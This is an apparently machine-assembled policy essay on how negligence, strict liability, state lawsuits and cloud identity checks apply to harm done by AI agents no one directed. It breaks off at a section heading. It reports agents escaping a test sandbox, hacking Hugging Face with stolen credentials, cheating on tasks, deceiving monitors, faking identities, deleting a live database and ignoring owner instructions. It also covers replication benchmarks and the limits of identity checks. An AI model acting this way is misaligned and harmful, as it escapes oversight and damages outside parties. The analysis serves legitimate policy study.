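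Some proposals combine both approaches. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would require agents that take economically significant actions to carry registered credentials, and businesses to check those credentials before dealing with them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would tie every agent that does anything consequential to an identified legal person. Tying agents to people again makes the rules depend on finding someone, but businesses can turn away unregistered agents without doing so. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that as more businesses did this, an agent copying itself from computer to computer would find fewer resources. Checking registration would do less against agents with stolen credentials, like those at Hugging Face.

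Some instruments work without a wrongdoer but do not directly prevent harm. *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, an article from the international law firm Clifford Chance, favours compulsory insurance or a common fund that would pay victims without proof of fault. A fund would pay only after the damage, so it would not directly prevent any. However, the article predicts that insurers would charge less for safer systems, which would give companies a reason to build them.

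### The objection that the instruments need different things

The main objection to the argument is that it treats the instruments as more alike than they are. When an honest operator's agent causes damage, the human-bad-actor assumption is wrong only about intent. The operator can still be found, which is most of what the instruments other than criminal law require.

Some AI misuse rules limit harm even when no one intends it. A cloud company that has verified its customer knows whom to contact when the customer's agent starts attacking other computers, and it can cut off the computing power whether or not the customer is to blame. Chips that never left the United States cannot run any agent, safe or harmful, in the country that wanted them. A model that only a few organisations may use has fewer chances to go wrong.

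Even criminal law does not always require that someone intended the damage. One clause of the main US hacking statute requires only recklessness about the damage, though the unauthorised access must still be intentional. Ballard Spahr (2026), a US law firm, cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers and done its damage without further direction from him. The firm concludes that the statute could support liability whether one blames a rogue AI or human hubris. The comparison is imperfect, since Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents.

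If just one of the four instruments stopped half of the undirected harms, instead of the 5% the argument supposes, about 86 would get past all four instead of 163, and the overall rate of joint failure would fall from 21% to about 14%. The argument fails as a claim about all undirected harm, because where there is a known operator, the instruments are weak to different degrees and for partly different reasons. In those cases, improving one instrument could considerably reduce the number of harms that get past all four.

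Still, much of what the objection relies on helps stop a harm rather than prevent it. Knowing whom to contact helps only after someone has noticed the damage and traced it to an account. OpenAI's own staff took days to connect the breach at Hugging Face with their agents.

### The reply from the case with no operator

Defenders of the argument can reply that although the instruments rely on different parts of the assumption, all of those parts fail together when a system has no operator, or none that anyone can find. A cloud company then has no customer to contact, a prosecutor has no defendant, and an export official cannot question an end user who no longer exists. The developer may have approved an applicant long ago, but withdrawing that approval would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

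Suppose that 50 of the 200 undirected harms in the calculation have no operator and that the four instruments stop none of them. Adding more instruments of the same kind would not stop those 50, so joint failure could never fall below 5%. Making an instrument more effective against honest operators would not lower that minimum either.

Investigators may also face this case more often than the number of truly ownerless systems suggests, because an operator may exist but be impossible to find in time. For the instruments, the effect is much the same as having no operator. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI safety about how to detect a system outside human control. In an ordinary break-in, an analyst asks who did it and draws on what is known about the goals of criminals and governments. With an AI system, the analyst must first ask whether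 the system was misaligned, hijacked by a person, or working normally in unusual conditions. One investigator compared the problem to an alien invasion, because nothing known about human attackers would explain the intruder's goals.

The reply shows that the instruments can all fail together, but not how often they would. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues judged that existing systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities an agent would need to escape and acquire resources by itself, though they thought the gap was narrowing rapidly. A month later, OpenAI's agents escaped and used outside computers, but the company could still shut them down. There is no confirmed case of a system that has outlasted its operator's control.

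Even a system with no operator has to run on somebody's computers. Bollinger and colleagues argue that an agent as capable as the leading models must send its reasoning through a small number of cloud providers, and that these providers' traffic is therefore the most reliable place to look for such an agent. Outsiders would see much less of agents that run entirely on local machines. A cloud provider could also refuse service without a verified customer, which would stop a system that had nobody behind it. But a system may have acquired its account while it still had an operator. The invoice-chasing agent of a bankrupt firm would have passed the check when the firm was in business, and the provider would have no reason to check again until the prepaid rent ran out.

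## The view that a company can always be made to answer

In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that AI agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Some officials and scholars think this description leaves out most of what happened. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI had trained them, switched off their filters, set them a hacking task and left them running. If those decisions make the company answerable for the result, it matters much less that nobody intended the harm. The relevant law is mostly civil law, under which a victim or a government sues for money or a court order and seldom has to prove intent.

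This view is strong when the company is known, solvent and within a court's jurisdiction. OpenAI met all three conditions, so the Hugging Face case is an easy test of the view.

### Hammers and dogs

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reports that he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at a conference in Austin on 25 September. He recalled a joke in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does. He compared agents to a hammer and said, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

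Ferguson said that in many cases the audit trails, the records of what a system did, had shown that the agents were following instructions. In the Hugging Face attack, however, the agents went beyond their instructions. Ferguson may still be right about who should pay, but the comparison to a hammer does not explain why, because a hammer does nothing on its own.

Security technologist Bruce Schneier compares autonomous AI systems to dogs. "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue.' It's your dog," he says in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. A dog can do things its owner never wanted, but Schneier still holds the owner responsible. He thinks the real problem is that corporations deploy autonomous systems and then avoid responsibility for the harm.

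The two comparisons can also point to different companies. Ferguson blames whoever uses the tool, who may not be its maker. In 2024, when he was still a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC settlement that penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson objected to punishing a developer for the possibility that other people might use a general-purpose tool to deceive. The distinction didn't matter at Hugging Face because OpenAI was both developer and operator. When a customer runs the agent, the customer is the first to blame under Ferguson's reasoning.

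### Hilbert's five layers of choice

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, offers a more systematic way to find the people behind a harm. His 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*) divides the life of an AI system into five layers of human decisions. He argues that courts can assign responsibility for those decisions under existing legal principles, without first deciding whether a machine can think.

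The table applies his layers to the Hugging Face case.

| Layer | Decisions it covers | OpenAI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What counts as success | Retrieving a flag from each practice program |
| Training and alignment | Data, design and feedback | Training the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents |
| Deployment | Setting, permissions and safeguards | Switching off the filters and relying on a sandbox |
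| User's instructions | The immediate request | Assigning ExploitGym tasks, some of which were impossible |
| Ongoing care | Monitoring and response to problems | Resuming the tests on 7 July, after agents had brought down an internal service |

OpenAI made the main decision in every row, but a decision alone does not create liability. At each layer, Hilbert asks whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how responsibility should be divided. The second question is usually the hardest, and it includes whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger.

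Hilbert argues that a company can be responsible for a failure even if it could not predict the system's exact output, as long as that kind of failure was known. By July, OpenAI's agents had already used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, so another escape was foreseeable even if nobody could have guessed that Hugging Face would be the target. In a different case, the company might not be responsible. Hilbert's framework therefore supports the claim that someone can always be questioned about a failure, but not the stronger claim that someone is always liable for it.

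### What Hugging Face would have to prove

Negligence is the ordinary civil claim for harm that nobody intended. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, that the defendant took less than reasonable care, and that this caused a loss that the law compensates. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, considers how Hugging Face would fare with such a claim and expects the standard of care to be the most difficult part. A claimant must first establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing a leading model, when developers themselves cannot verify whether a model is aligned. It must then show that the developer fell short, using evidence that the developer holds.

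Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably when it relaxed the models' safeguards. He doubts this would be enough, because testing a less constrained model has benefits and a court would judge the decision by what OpenAI knew at the time.

But Weil wrote within days of OpenAI's first announcement, before the company published its history of the earlier escapes. A claimant could now argue that OpenAI knew of the danger and restarted the tests anyway. OpenAI has also admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Hugging Face could use those researchers' advice to help supply the missing standard.

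OpenAI could dispute causation, since the agents' route depended on a previously unknown software flaw and on other people's exposed credentials. A court might then divide the blame, as Hilbert's third question allows. Hilbert also proposes that when foreseeable harm occurs, the company should have to show that it took adequate care. That requirement would help claimants who cannot see the company's records, but it is not a general rule in AI lawsuits today.

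### Why an agent is not an employee

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI was careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if it hired, trained and instructed that employee carefully.

Weil explains why this rule does not apply to an AI system. Under it, an employer is liable only if an employee has broken a legal duty, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties to break. The main US hacking statute does not help Hugging Face either, because Weil reads its intent requirement as written for humans. Hugging Face therefore has to go back to looking for carelessness among the people at OpenAI.

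Lawmakers could change this by treating an AI system as if it had such duties. The company's liability would then depend on the goal the system was pursuing. Weil compares the company to a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer uses too much force at the door and breaks a customer's arm, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Similarly, a company would be liable for a system's misconduct in pursuit of its assigned task, but probably not for misconduct in pursuit of a goal that the system had acquired in training and the developer never intended.

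Weil treats the Hugging Face attack as done in pursuit of an assigned task, because the agents wanted a top score on the test OpenAI had given them. The later investigation makes this less clear, because some agents prioritized shared research on how to cheat over their individual tasks. A court would have to decide whether an agent that gave up its task to help others cheat was still doing its job.

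The distinction would also give victims the least protection against the most misaligned systems. An operator would be liable if its agent broke into a hospital's computer systems to finish an assignment, but might not be if the agent did so for some purpose of its own. Courts would often struggle to tell these cases apart, since even the developer may not know what goal its model was pursuing.

### Strict liability and wild animals

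Weil's preferred solution avoids questions about the agent's motives. Some activities remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and the law makes whoever does them pay for the resulting harm without proof of fault. His examples are blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. The rule covers only harm that comes from the danger that makes the activity special. If a zoo's tiger mauls a visitor, the rule makes the zoo pay no matter how good the cage was, but it doesn't apply if the visitor slips on a wet path beside the cage.

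He argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in this category. OpenAI had written rules against such an attack, trained its models to follow them and tested the models in an isolated environment, but the attack still happened. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses and that the harm was of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. Both seem easy to prove, because OpenAI has named its own models as the attackers, and the risk that an agent will ignore its rules and break out is what makes such tests dangerous.

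Strict liability would also make useful tests more expensive. A developer could still test a model with its filters off, but it would have to pay for any escape, which would give it a financial reason to build a better sandbox first. The added expense seems fair if the test is worth running, since Hugging Face got no say in the risk.

No court has yet applied the wild-animal rule to a developer in a case like this one. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, but that suit concerns the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. Weil points to bills in Rhode Island and New York that would come closer to his proposal. Under these bills, the developer would pay, however careful it had been, if an AI system did something for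 which a human would be liable and no user or intermediary had intended it or been negligent.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court, the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". It does not allege that anyone at the company wanted the attack.

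IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second claim is public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

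Part of the first claim depends on what OpenAI told the public. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI promised safety while building models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors. A company that had made no promises would be harder to sue for deception, even if its agents had done the same damage.

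California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. "Losing control" must also be meant more loosely here than in the UN panel's definition, which even the Hugging Face attack did not meet.

California wants an injunction that would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties. Those penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each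 defendant, the penalties would total $400,000 and matter much less than the injunction. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every misled customer.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees another possible benefit in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. He told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that it could produce a fuller account of what happened. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and "just a smattering of publicly available information". A settlement before trial could keep the rest of the information private.

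OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. That claim could help OpenAI argue that its care was normal for the industry, but it makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. No court has ruled on the allegations.

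California is the only state in this suit. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or other people. Fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, Myrow reports. A coalition that includes Pennsylvania has gone further and called on the company to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it can show that it is safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI could refuse these demands unless a court backed them.

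### The federal inquiry

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC's industry-wide investigation covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency has not accused any of them of breaking the law over these incidents. Myrow warns that such investigations can take years, and Hilbert lists this slowness among the main gaps in his own approach, since AI systems keep running at enormous scale while a case proceeds.

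Ferguson wants to use the FTC's existing powers. He suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. That would help in cases like the Indian one, where the victims noticed nothing until the developers told them, but not in cases where the developer hadn't noticed either.

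### Several companies and one agent

OpenAI trained, ran and tested the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but these tasks are often split between companies. In October, Trajectory Labs, an AI testing company, gave an impossible task to agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model to see whether they would behave like OpenAI's agents even with safeguards on. The company often told them to "NEVER stop, NEVER give up", and in some runs they had internet access. The agents tried to hack the live website of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, and used false identities to ask its employees for test answers. Both organisations say that the agents reached no private data.

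In Hilbert's terms, Google made the decisions about training, while Trajectory Labs chose the task and most of the setting. If the agents had done serious damage, each company could have blamed the other. Under the bills that Weil describes, Google would have to pay without being at fault only if Trajectory Labs had been neither malicious nor negligent. Google would therefore have had a reason to argue that Trajectory Labs was negligent. If that argument had succeeded, Epoch AI could have been left with a claim against a much smaller company.

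Hilbert suggests the US Superfund law on hazardous waste as a model. Under that law, one polluter can sometimes have to pay for the entire cleanup when nobody can divide the harm between several. The victim then does not have to work out how much each company contributed before anyone pays. Applying this rule to AI would take new legislation or a court willing to extend it.

Contracts complicate the matter further when the victim is also a customer. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a problem with its credentials, found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the firm's live database. A customer in this position may have accepted terms that limit what it can recover from the supplier,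 and may even have promised to cover the supplier's costs if somebody else sues.

Such terms bind only the companies that agree to them. PocketOS's agreements would not bar a car rental business that lost its bookings from suing Cursor or Anthropic, though the business would still have to prove negligence or find another legal basis. Contracts therefore do little to weaken claims by outsiders like Hugging Face, but they can leave customers with losses they had little power to prevent.

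Product settings can shift responsibility too. Two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to open other apps on employees' accounts at NewCore, an AI security company. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. At the time there was no switch to disable the behaviour. xAI then added one, left the behaviour on by default and told NewCore to turn it off. If this happens again, xAI can argue that the customer should have used the switch.

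### When damages cannot cover the harm

A court can make a company pay only what it has. The small firm whose agent kept chasing invoices after the firm closed would have nothing left to pay the people the agent harassed. The same problem arises for a rich company if the damage is large enough. A company that can't be made to pay for all the harm it might cause also has less reason to prevent that harm.

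In an invented example, a developer worth $50 billion plans a test with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 million. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $10 million to remove the risk, even though removing it would be worth $100 million to everyone else.

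Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance, starting when a developer first uses a model internally or even earlier. Insurers could then pay claims that exceed the company's wealth. He concedes that some risks are too large to insure, or too correlated, meaning that many claims would arrive at once. He wants courts to address those risks by awarding punitive damages after smaller incidents, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the company took.

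In the invented example, the developer ignores $95 million of expected harm. If the same test had a one in 100 chance of causing a minor break-in, a court would have to add $9.5 billion to the damages for that break-in to make up the difference. Judges would probably hesitate to award so much for an incident that did far less damage. They would also need a credible estimate of how likely the disaster had been, and Weil admits that the risk at Hugging Face may have been small.

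### When the victim has nobody to sue

A claim can fail even when the operator has money, if the operator is in another country. Myrow notes that California has an edge as OpenAI's home state. An Indian company could sue a foreign developer in India and win, but if the developer kept no money there, the company would need a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment. If the courts in the developer's country refused to cooperate, the developer might never pay.

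An unknown operator is a harder problem. California's suit leaves room for 100 defendants the state has not yet named, so a case can begin before the claimant knows everyone involved. But a court cannot collect money from a defendant nobody identifies, and Hilbert's proposed duty to show adequate care would apply only to a company the claimant had already found. Weil observes that OpenAI removed this obstacle by identifying itself. Otherwise, Hugging Face might still have had nobody to sue.

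## The view that identity checks work whatever the motive

A victim who cannot find the operator of an AI system has nobody to sue, but a cloud company can refuse an account to an applicant whose identity it cannot establish. Supporters of know-your-customer rules can therefore argue that a system with no operator is the easiest case for an identity check, even though it is the hardest for a court.

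The argument is strongest when an AI system tries to rent computers in its own right, and much weaker when an agent uses an existing account or password, as most of the agents in the 2026 incidents did.

### What a system needs once it has no operator

An escaped copy of a leading model would probably have to rent the powerful chips it needs. For that it would need money, a means of payment and an account, each of which comes from a business that can ask who the customer is. If the law requires customers to be verified people or companies, the business must turn away an AI system for the same reason it turns away a fraudster with a false name, without having to know what either intended.

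Egan and Heim drew this conclusion from their example of a model that behaves like a computer worm. They wanted checks to limit access to "legitimate legal entities" so that a rogue AI system could not obtain computing power for itself. But they designed their scheme mainly to address China's use of American chips and the training of dangerous models.

### A threshold set for training

Under the scheme, a cloud provider would use the chip hours it bills to work out the total computing operations each customer had used. It might set warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold. A customer who reached the threshold would have to pass a full identity check or lose access. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing power used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached it.

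A company above the threshold might have to supply proof of incorporation, a list of its directors, and the names, home addresses and government identification numbers of its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against official registers and ask what the computing power was for. Grounds for reporting a customer to the government could include untraceable funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than leading models need.

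The answer about purpose would be hard to verify because cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell services that technically prevent the provider from seeing customers' data. The scheme would therefore give the government a reliable list of who was using a great deal of computing power, but less certainty about why.

The high threshold would exempt most escaped agents as well as ordinary customers. Running a copy of a model takes far less computing power than training one, and Egan and Heim leave running models outside the scope of their proposal. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour, a copy that rented one machine would take about 1,900 years to spend $50 million. A thousand copies would take nearly two years, and they could split their spending among several providers.

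When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts. Egan and Heim expect people to split their computing between providers in the same way to avoid the full check. Providers could share information to catch this, although competition law may restrict what they can tell one another. Even then, a worm-like model would face the full check only if it used computing power on the scale of a major training run. For customers below that scale, Egan and Heim suggest a lighter check, which the US government was already planning.

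### The rule proposed in January 2024

An executive order of January 2021 required the US government to propose identity checks for cloud customers, and the Department of Commerce (2024) published a draft rule three years later. The rule would apply to any US company that rents out processing, storage or similar computing resources. It would require identity checks however little computing power a customer uses, even on a free trial (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies).

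Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain the customer's name, address, means of payment, e-mail address and telephone number. It would verify the customer's identity with documents or in some other way. It would also log the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, with dates and times, and keep all these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

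An AI system cannot be a customer under the rule's definitions, because a customer must be a natural person or a company or other organisation. But the rule does not require providers to refuse every applicant they cannot verify. Each provider would write its own procedures for these cases, which could allow restricted or closely monitored use while the checking continued. An AI system might get some computing time this way before the provider closed the account.

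Once a provider has established that a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the other requirements no longer apply. The provider must take reasonable care to find out who a customer claiming to be American really is, so it would still have to check an escaped agent that made this claim. But the rule would not cover an American firm that had lost control of its agent.

The proposal would also require providers to report large training runs. A provider would have 15 days to tell the department once it knew that a foreign customer's order could result in a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The definition of such models covers those that could escape human oversight by deception. This duty depends on what a model could do, whatever its developer intends, but it applies only when the customer is foreign.

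| | Egan and Heim's scheme | The 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the check | Providers of large-scale computing power | US cloud companies and foreign firms that resell their services |
| Who has to pass it | Customers at or near the threshold | Foreign customers and beneficial owners |
| Computing power needed to trigger it | Roughly as much as GPT-4's training | Any amount |
| What the government hears about | Customers who match a high-risk profile | Large foreign training runs, and each provider's checking procedures |
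| An escaped agent renting one machine | Faces no full check | Faces a check if it applies for an account |

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposed rule's definition of covered services lacked "a coherent and rational scope". It also complained that the rule gave companies too little guidance on what a satisfactory checking programme would require.

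The department stopped taking comments on 29 April 2024 and seems to have gone no further. AGORA listed the rule as proposed but not enacted in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* gives its status as "processing consultation", dated the day comments closed. Neither records a final rule or a withdrawal. Customer checks have since entered US policy by another route. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under a chip rule of November 2026, exporters are expected to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make.

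### What RepliBench tested

The best evidence that an identity check can stop an AI system comes from *RepliBench*, a benchmark that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new computers, acquiring money and computing power, and keeping the copies running outside human control. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families, though another passage in the Institute's summary gives the number of tasks as 65.

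The Institute ran the tests in a sandbox and, where it could, simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies. It tested seven models and published a breakdown for the best five. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When only the hardest versions of the tasks were used, this fell to nine families.

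This measure is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten tries slightly more than half the time. An escaped system could also try repeatedly, but a real company might notice a string of failed applications.

The models were good at using cloud providers' websites, choosing suitable machines and handling cryptocurrency. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a task that required passing a simple identity check under a false identity. The AI Security Institute concluded that models would face "significant barriers" in the ordinary financial system without human help.

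The models did badly when a check asked for evidence of a person, which supports the case for identity checks. Many online services instead confirm a new customer by sending a code to an e-mail address or telephone, which establishes only that the applicant can receive messages. However, the Institute had banks and similar businesses in mind, and models that can handle cryptocurrency may not need a bank. A cloud provider that accepts cryptocurrency without asking who is paying would let them avoid the bank's check, which is a reason to put a check at the cloud provider as well.

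Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not attempted, and others skipped steps that seemed unethical, so a low score on the benchmark does not always mean a model lacks the ability. The failures on the identity check do look like real inability, because the models often produced crude forgeries. Image generators had already improved since the test, and the Institute predicted that later models would do substantially better.

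### Results since then

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives combined results for 11 of the 20 families. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The Institute lists identity checks among the skills RepliBench measures but gives no separate score for them, so a model could exceed 60% overall and still fail every identity check.

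The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models were best at the early stages of replication, obtaining computing power and money. They struggled more with installing copies on new machines and keeping them running. Identity checks apply at the early stages, so without them a system would face few obstacles until it tried to spread. The Institute thought existing models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, and cautioned that even a perfect score on its tests would not establish that a model could do so, or that it would try without being asked.

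The Institute does not appear to have published a newer score for the identity check, so the complete failure it reported in 2025 describes models that are now old. During tests in 2026, some agents invented identities when trying to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and others did so when asking Epoch AI's staff for test answers. These incidents are evidence that agents will pretend to be people, but they are little evidence of whether agents can pass a formal check, because the people they dealt with had not asked for documents.

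METR, whose researchers later helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, argued in 2024 that an AI system's lack of legal standing would not decisively prevent it from replicating outside human control. A system that cannot sign a contract in its own name might still find a provider that does not check, or a person willing to sign for it. RepliBench gives some reason to think that in 2025 the barrier was higher than METR had suggested, since no model passed even a simple check. But the Institute's conclusion applied only to models without human help, so much of METR's argument still stands. The Hugging Face attack supports METR in a different way, because agents there obtained computing power and access largely by using other people's credentials.

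### Whose account the agent uses

An agent working on its operator's account does not have to pass the check, because the operator has already passed it. Since April 2026, agents have even been able to open accounts for their users at Cloudflare, which hosts websites and software. According to Cloudflare (2026), the payments company Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and once the user accepts Cloudflare's terms, the agent can open an account, buy a web address and put software online.

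The account still belongs to a person whom Cloudflare can contact after any harm. A spending limit might help prevent the harm. Stripe by default limits an agent to spending $100 a month with any one provider, which restrains a misaligned agent whether or not its user is honest.

An account can also outlast its owner, as when the bankrupt firm's agent went on chasing invoices. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to verify their foreign customers' details periodically, which might have exposed such an account. But it set no interval for these reviews, and it would not have covered the firm if the owners were American.

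A developer that runs agents on its own computers has no outside provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might also monitor and record their own use of computing power. If a regulator had held such records in July 2026, Hugging Face might have been able to ask it whose agents they were. The records would have done less to prevent the attack, since OpenAI already knew who was running the agents and had failed to notice what they were doing.

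Stolen access is a harder problem because the provider's records then identify the wrong person. In the Hugging Face attack, those records would have led investigators to other victims.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, made a similar objection to the 2024 proposal, though it was thinking of human attackers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, which used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. ITIF doubted that identity checks would stop such a group and feared that they would divert attention and resources from finding attacks.

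The proposal partly addresses this by exempting a provider from the identity checks if the department approves its programme for detecting abuse. The provider would look for warning signs, such as unusual activity on an account or a report that someone had taken it over, and could respond by changing passwords or suspending the account. This would work against a human thief, an agent with a stolen password and an honest customer's agent that had gone wrong, because it depends on what the account is doing. The department offered the programme as an alternative to identity checks, but a provider would do better with both, because it can use monitoring to find the account causing harm and a verified identity to know whom to call about it.

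An agent has to pass the identity check only if it seeks its own account. Some companies now also sell checks that happen later. Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity* (2026) describes a Sumsub product that can ask for a live human before a large payout.

People already evade identity checks with false documents and shell companies, and a capable AI system might learn to do the same. It might also look for a provider in a country with weaker rules. Egan and Heim accept that the United States could drive some customers abroad if it acted alone. The 2024 proposal would have covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services, but not foreign companies that rent out their own computers.

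Even an imperfect check can be useful if it forces a system to find a human helper, because investigators can then identify a person connected to the harm. Police can question whoever signed for the account, and prosecutors can consider charges if that person knew what the account was for. A helper the system had deceived would probably be innocent but could still tell investigators what had happened.

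How much identity checks help depends on how often systems without an operator need a new account. In the earlier calculation, 50 such harms in every 1,000 got past all four instruments, which set a minimum of 5% for joint failure. If ten of the 50 came from systems that had to open an account, and identity checks stopped eight of those ten, the minimum would fall only to 4.2%. If 40 of the 50 did, and the checks stopped the same share, it would fall to 1.8%. There are no confirmed cases from which to estimate the real proportion. Systems will need their own accounts less often as long as people leave working passwords exposed on the internet.

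## The view that human misuse is still the main threat

Criminals also use exposed passwords, and on the public record they have done far more harm with them than AI agents acting without being asked. This is the practical case for keeping rules that target human wrongdoers. Because most of the damage comes from people who intend it, and governments have limited money and staff to prevent it, assuming a human bad actor is a sound basis for policy even if the assumption doesn't hold for every harm.

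The record so far supports this view, but that record is less reliable for predicting the next few years. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did limited damage mainly because of the goal they were pursuing, even though they had the access to do more.

### What Patel told Congress

Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress in September 2026 that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models in order to commit crimes, and he presented this as a choice about resources. He was answering Senator Josh Hawley, the Los Angeles Times reports, and added that the government could not punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then took and changed. He had said much the same at an earlier bitcoin conference, where he and Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that developers who do not knowingly help crime are not federal targets, according to crypto.news'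 *FBI director says AI now powers crime fighting as crypto scams grow* (2026).

Police have to choose their cases, and it is reasonable to pursue a gang that robs banks over a company whose test went wrong. But Patel's criterion describes neither of them well. No criminal had altered OpenAI's models before the Hugging Face attack. The criminals and spies described below mostly used ordinary models not built for crime, so a literal focus on the creators of criminal models would miss them too. Patel can hardly have meant to exclude them, since the FBI's cyber strategy, released the same month, aims to counter "malicious cyber activity" in general, and Blanche has promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law.

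### Who did what in the 2025 espionage campaign

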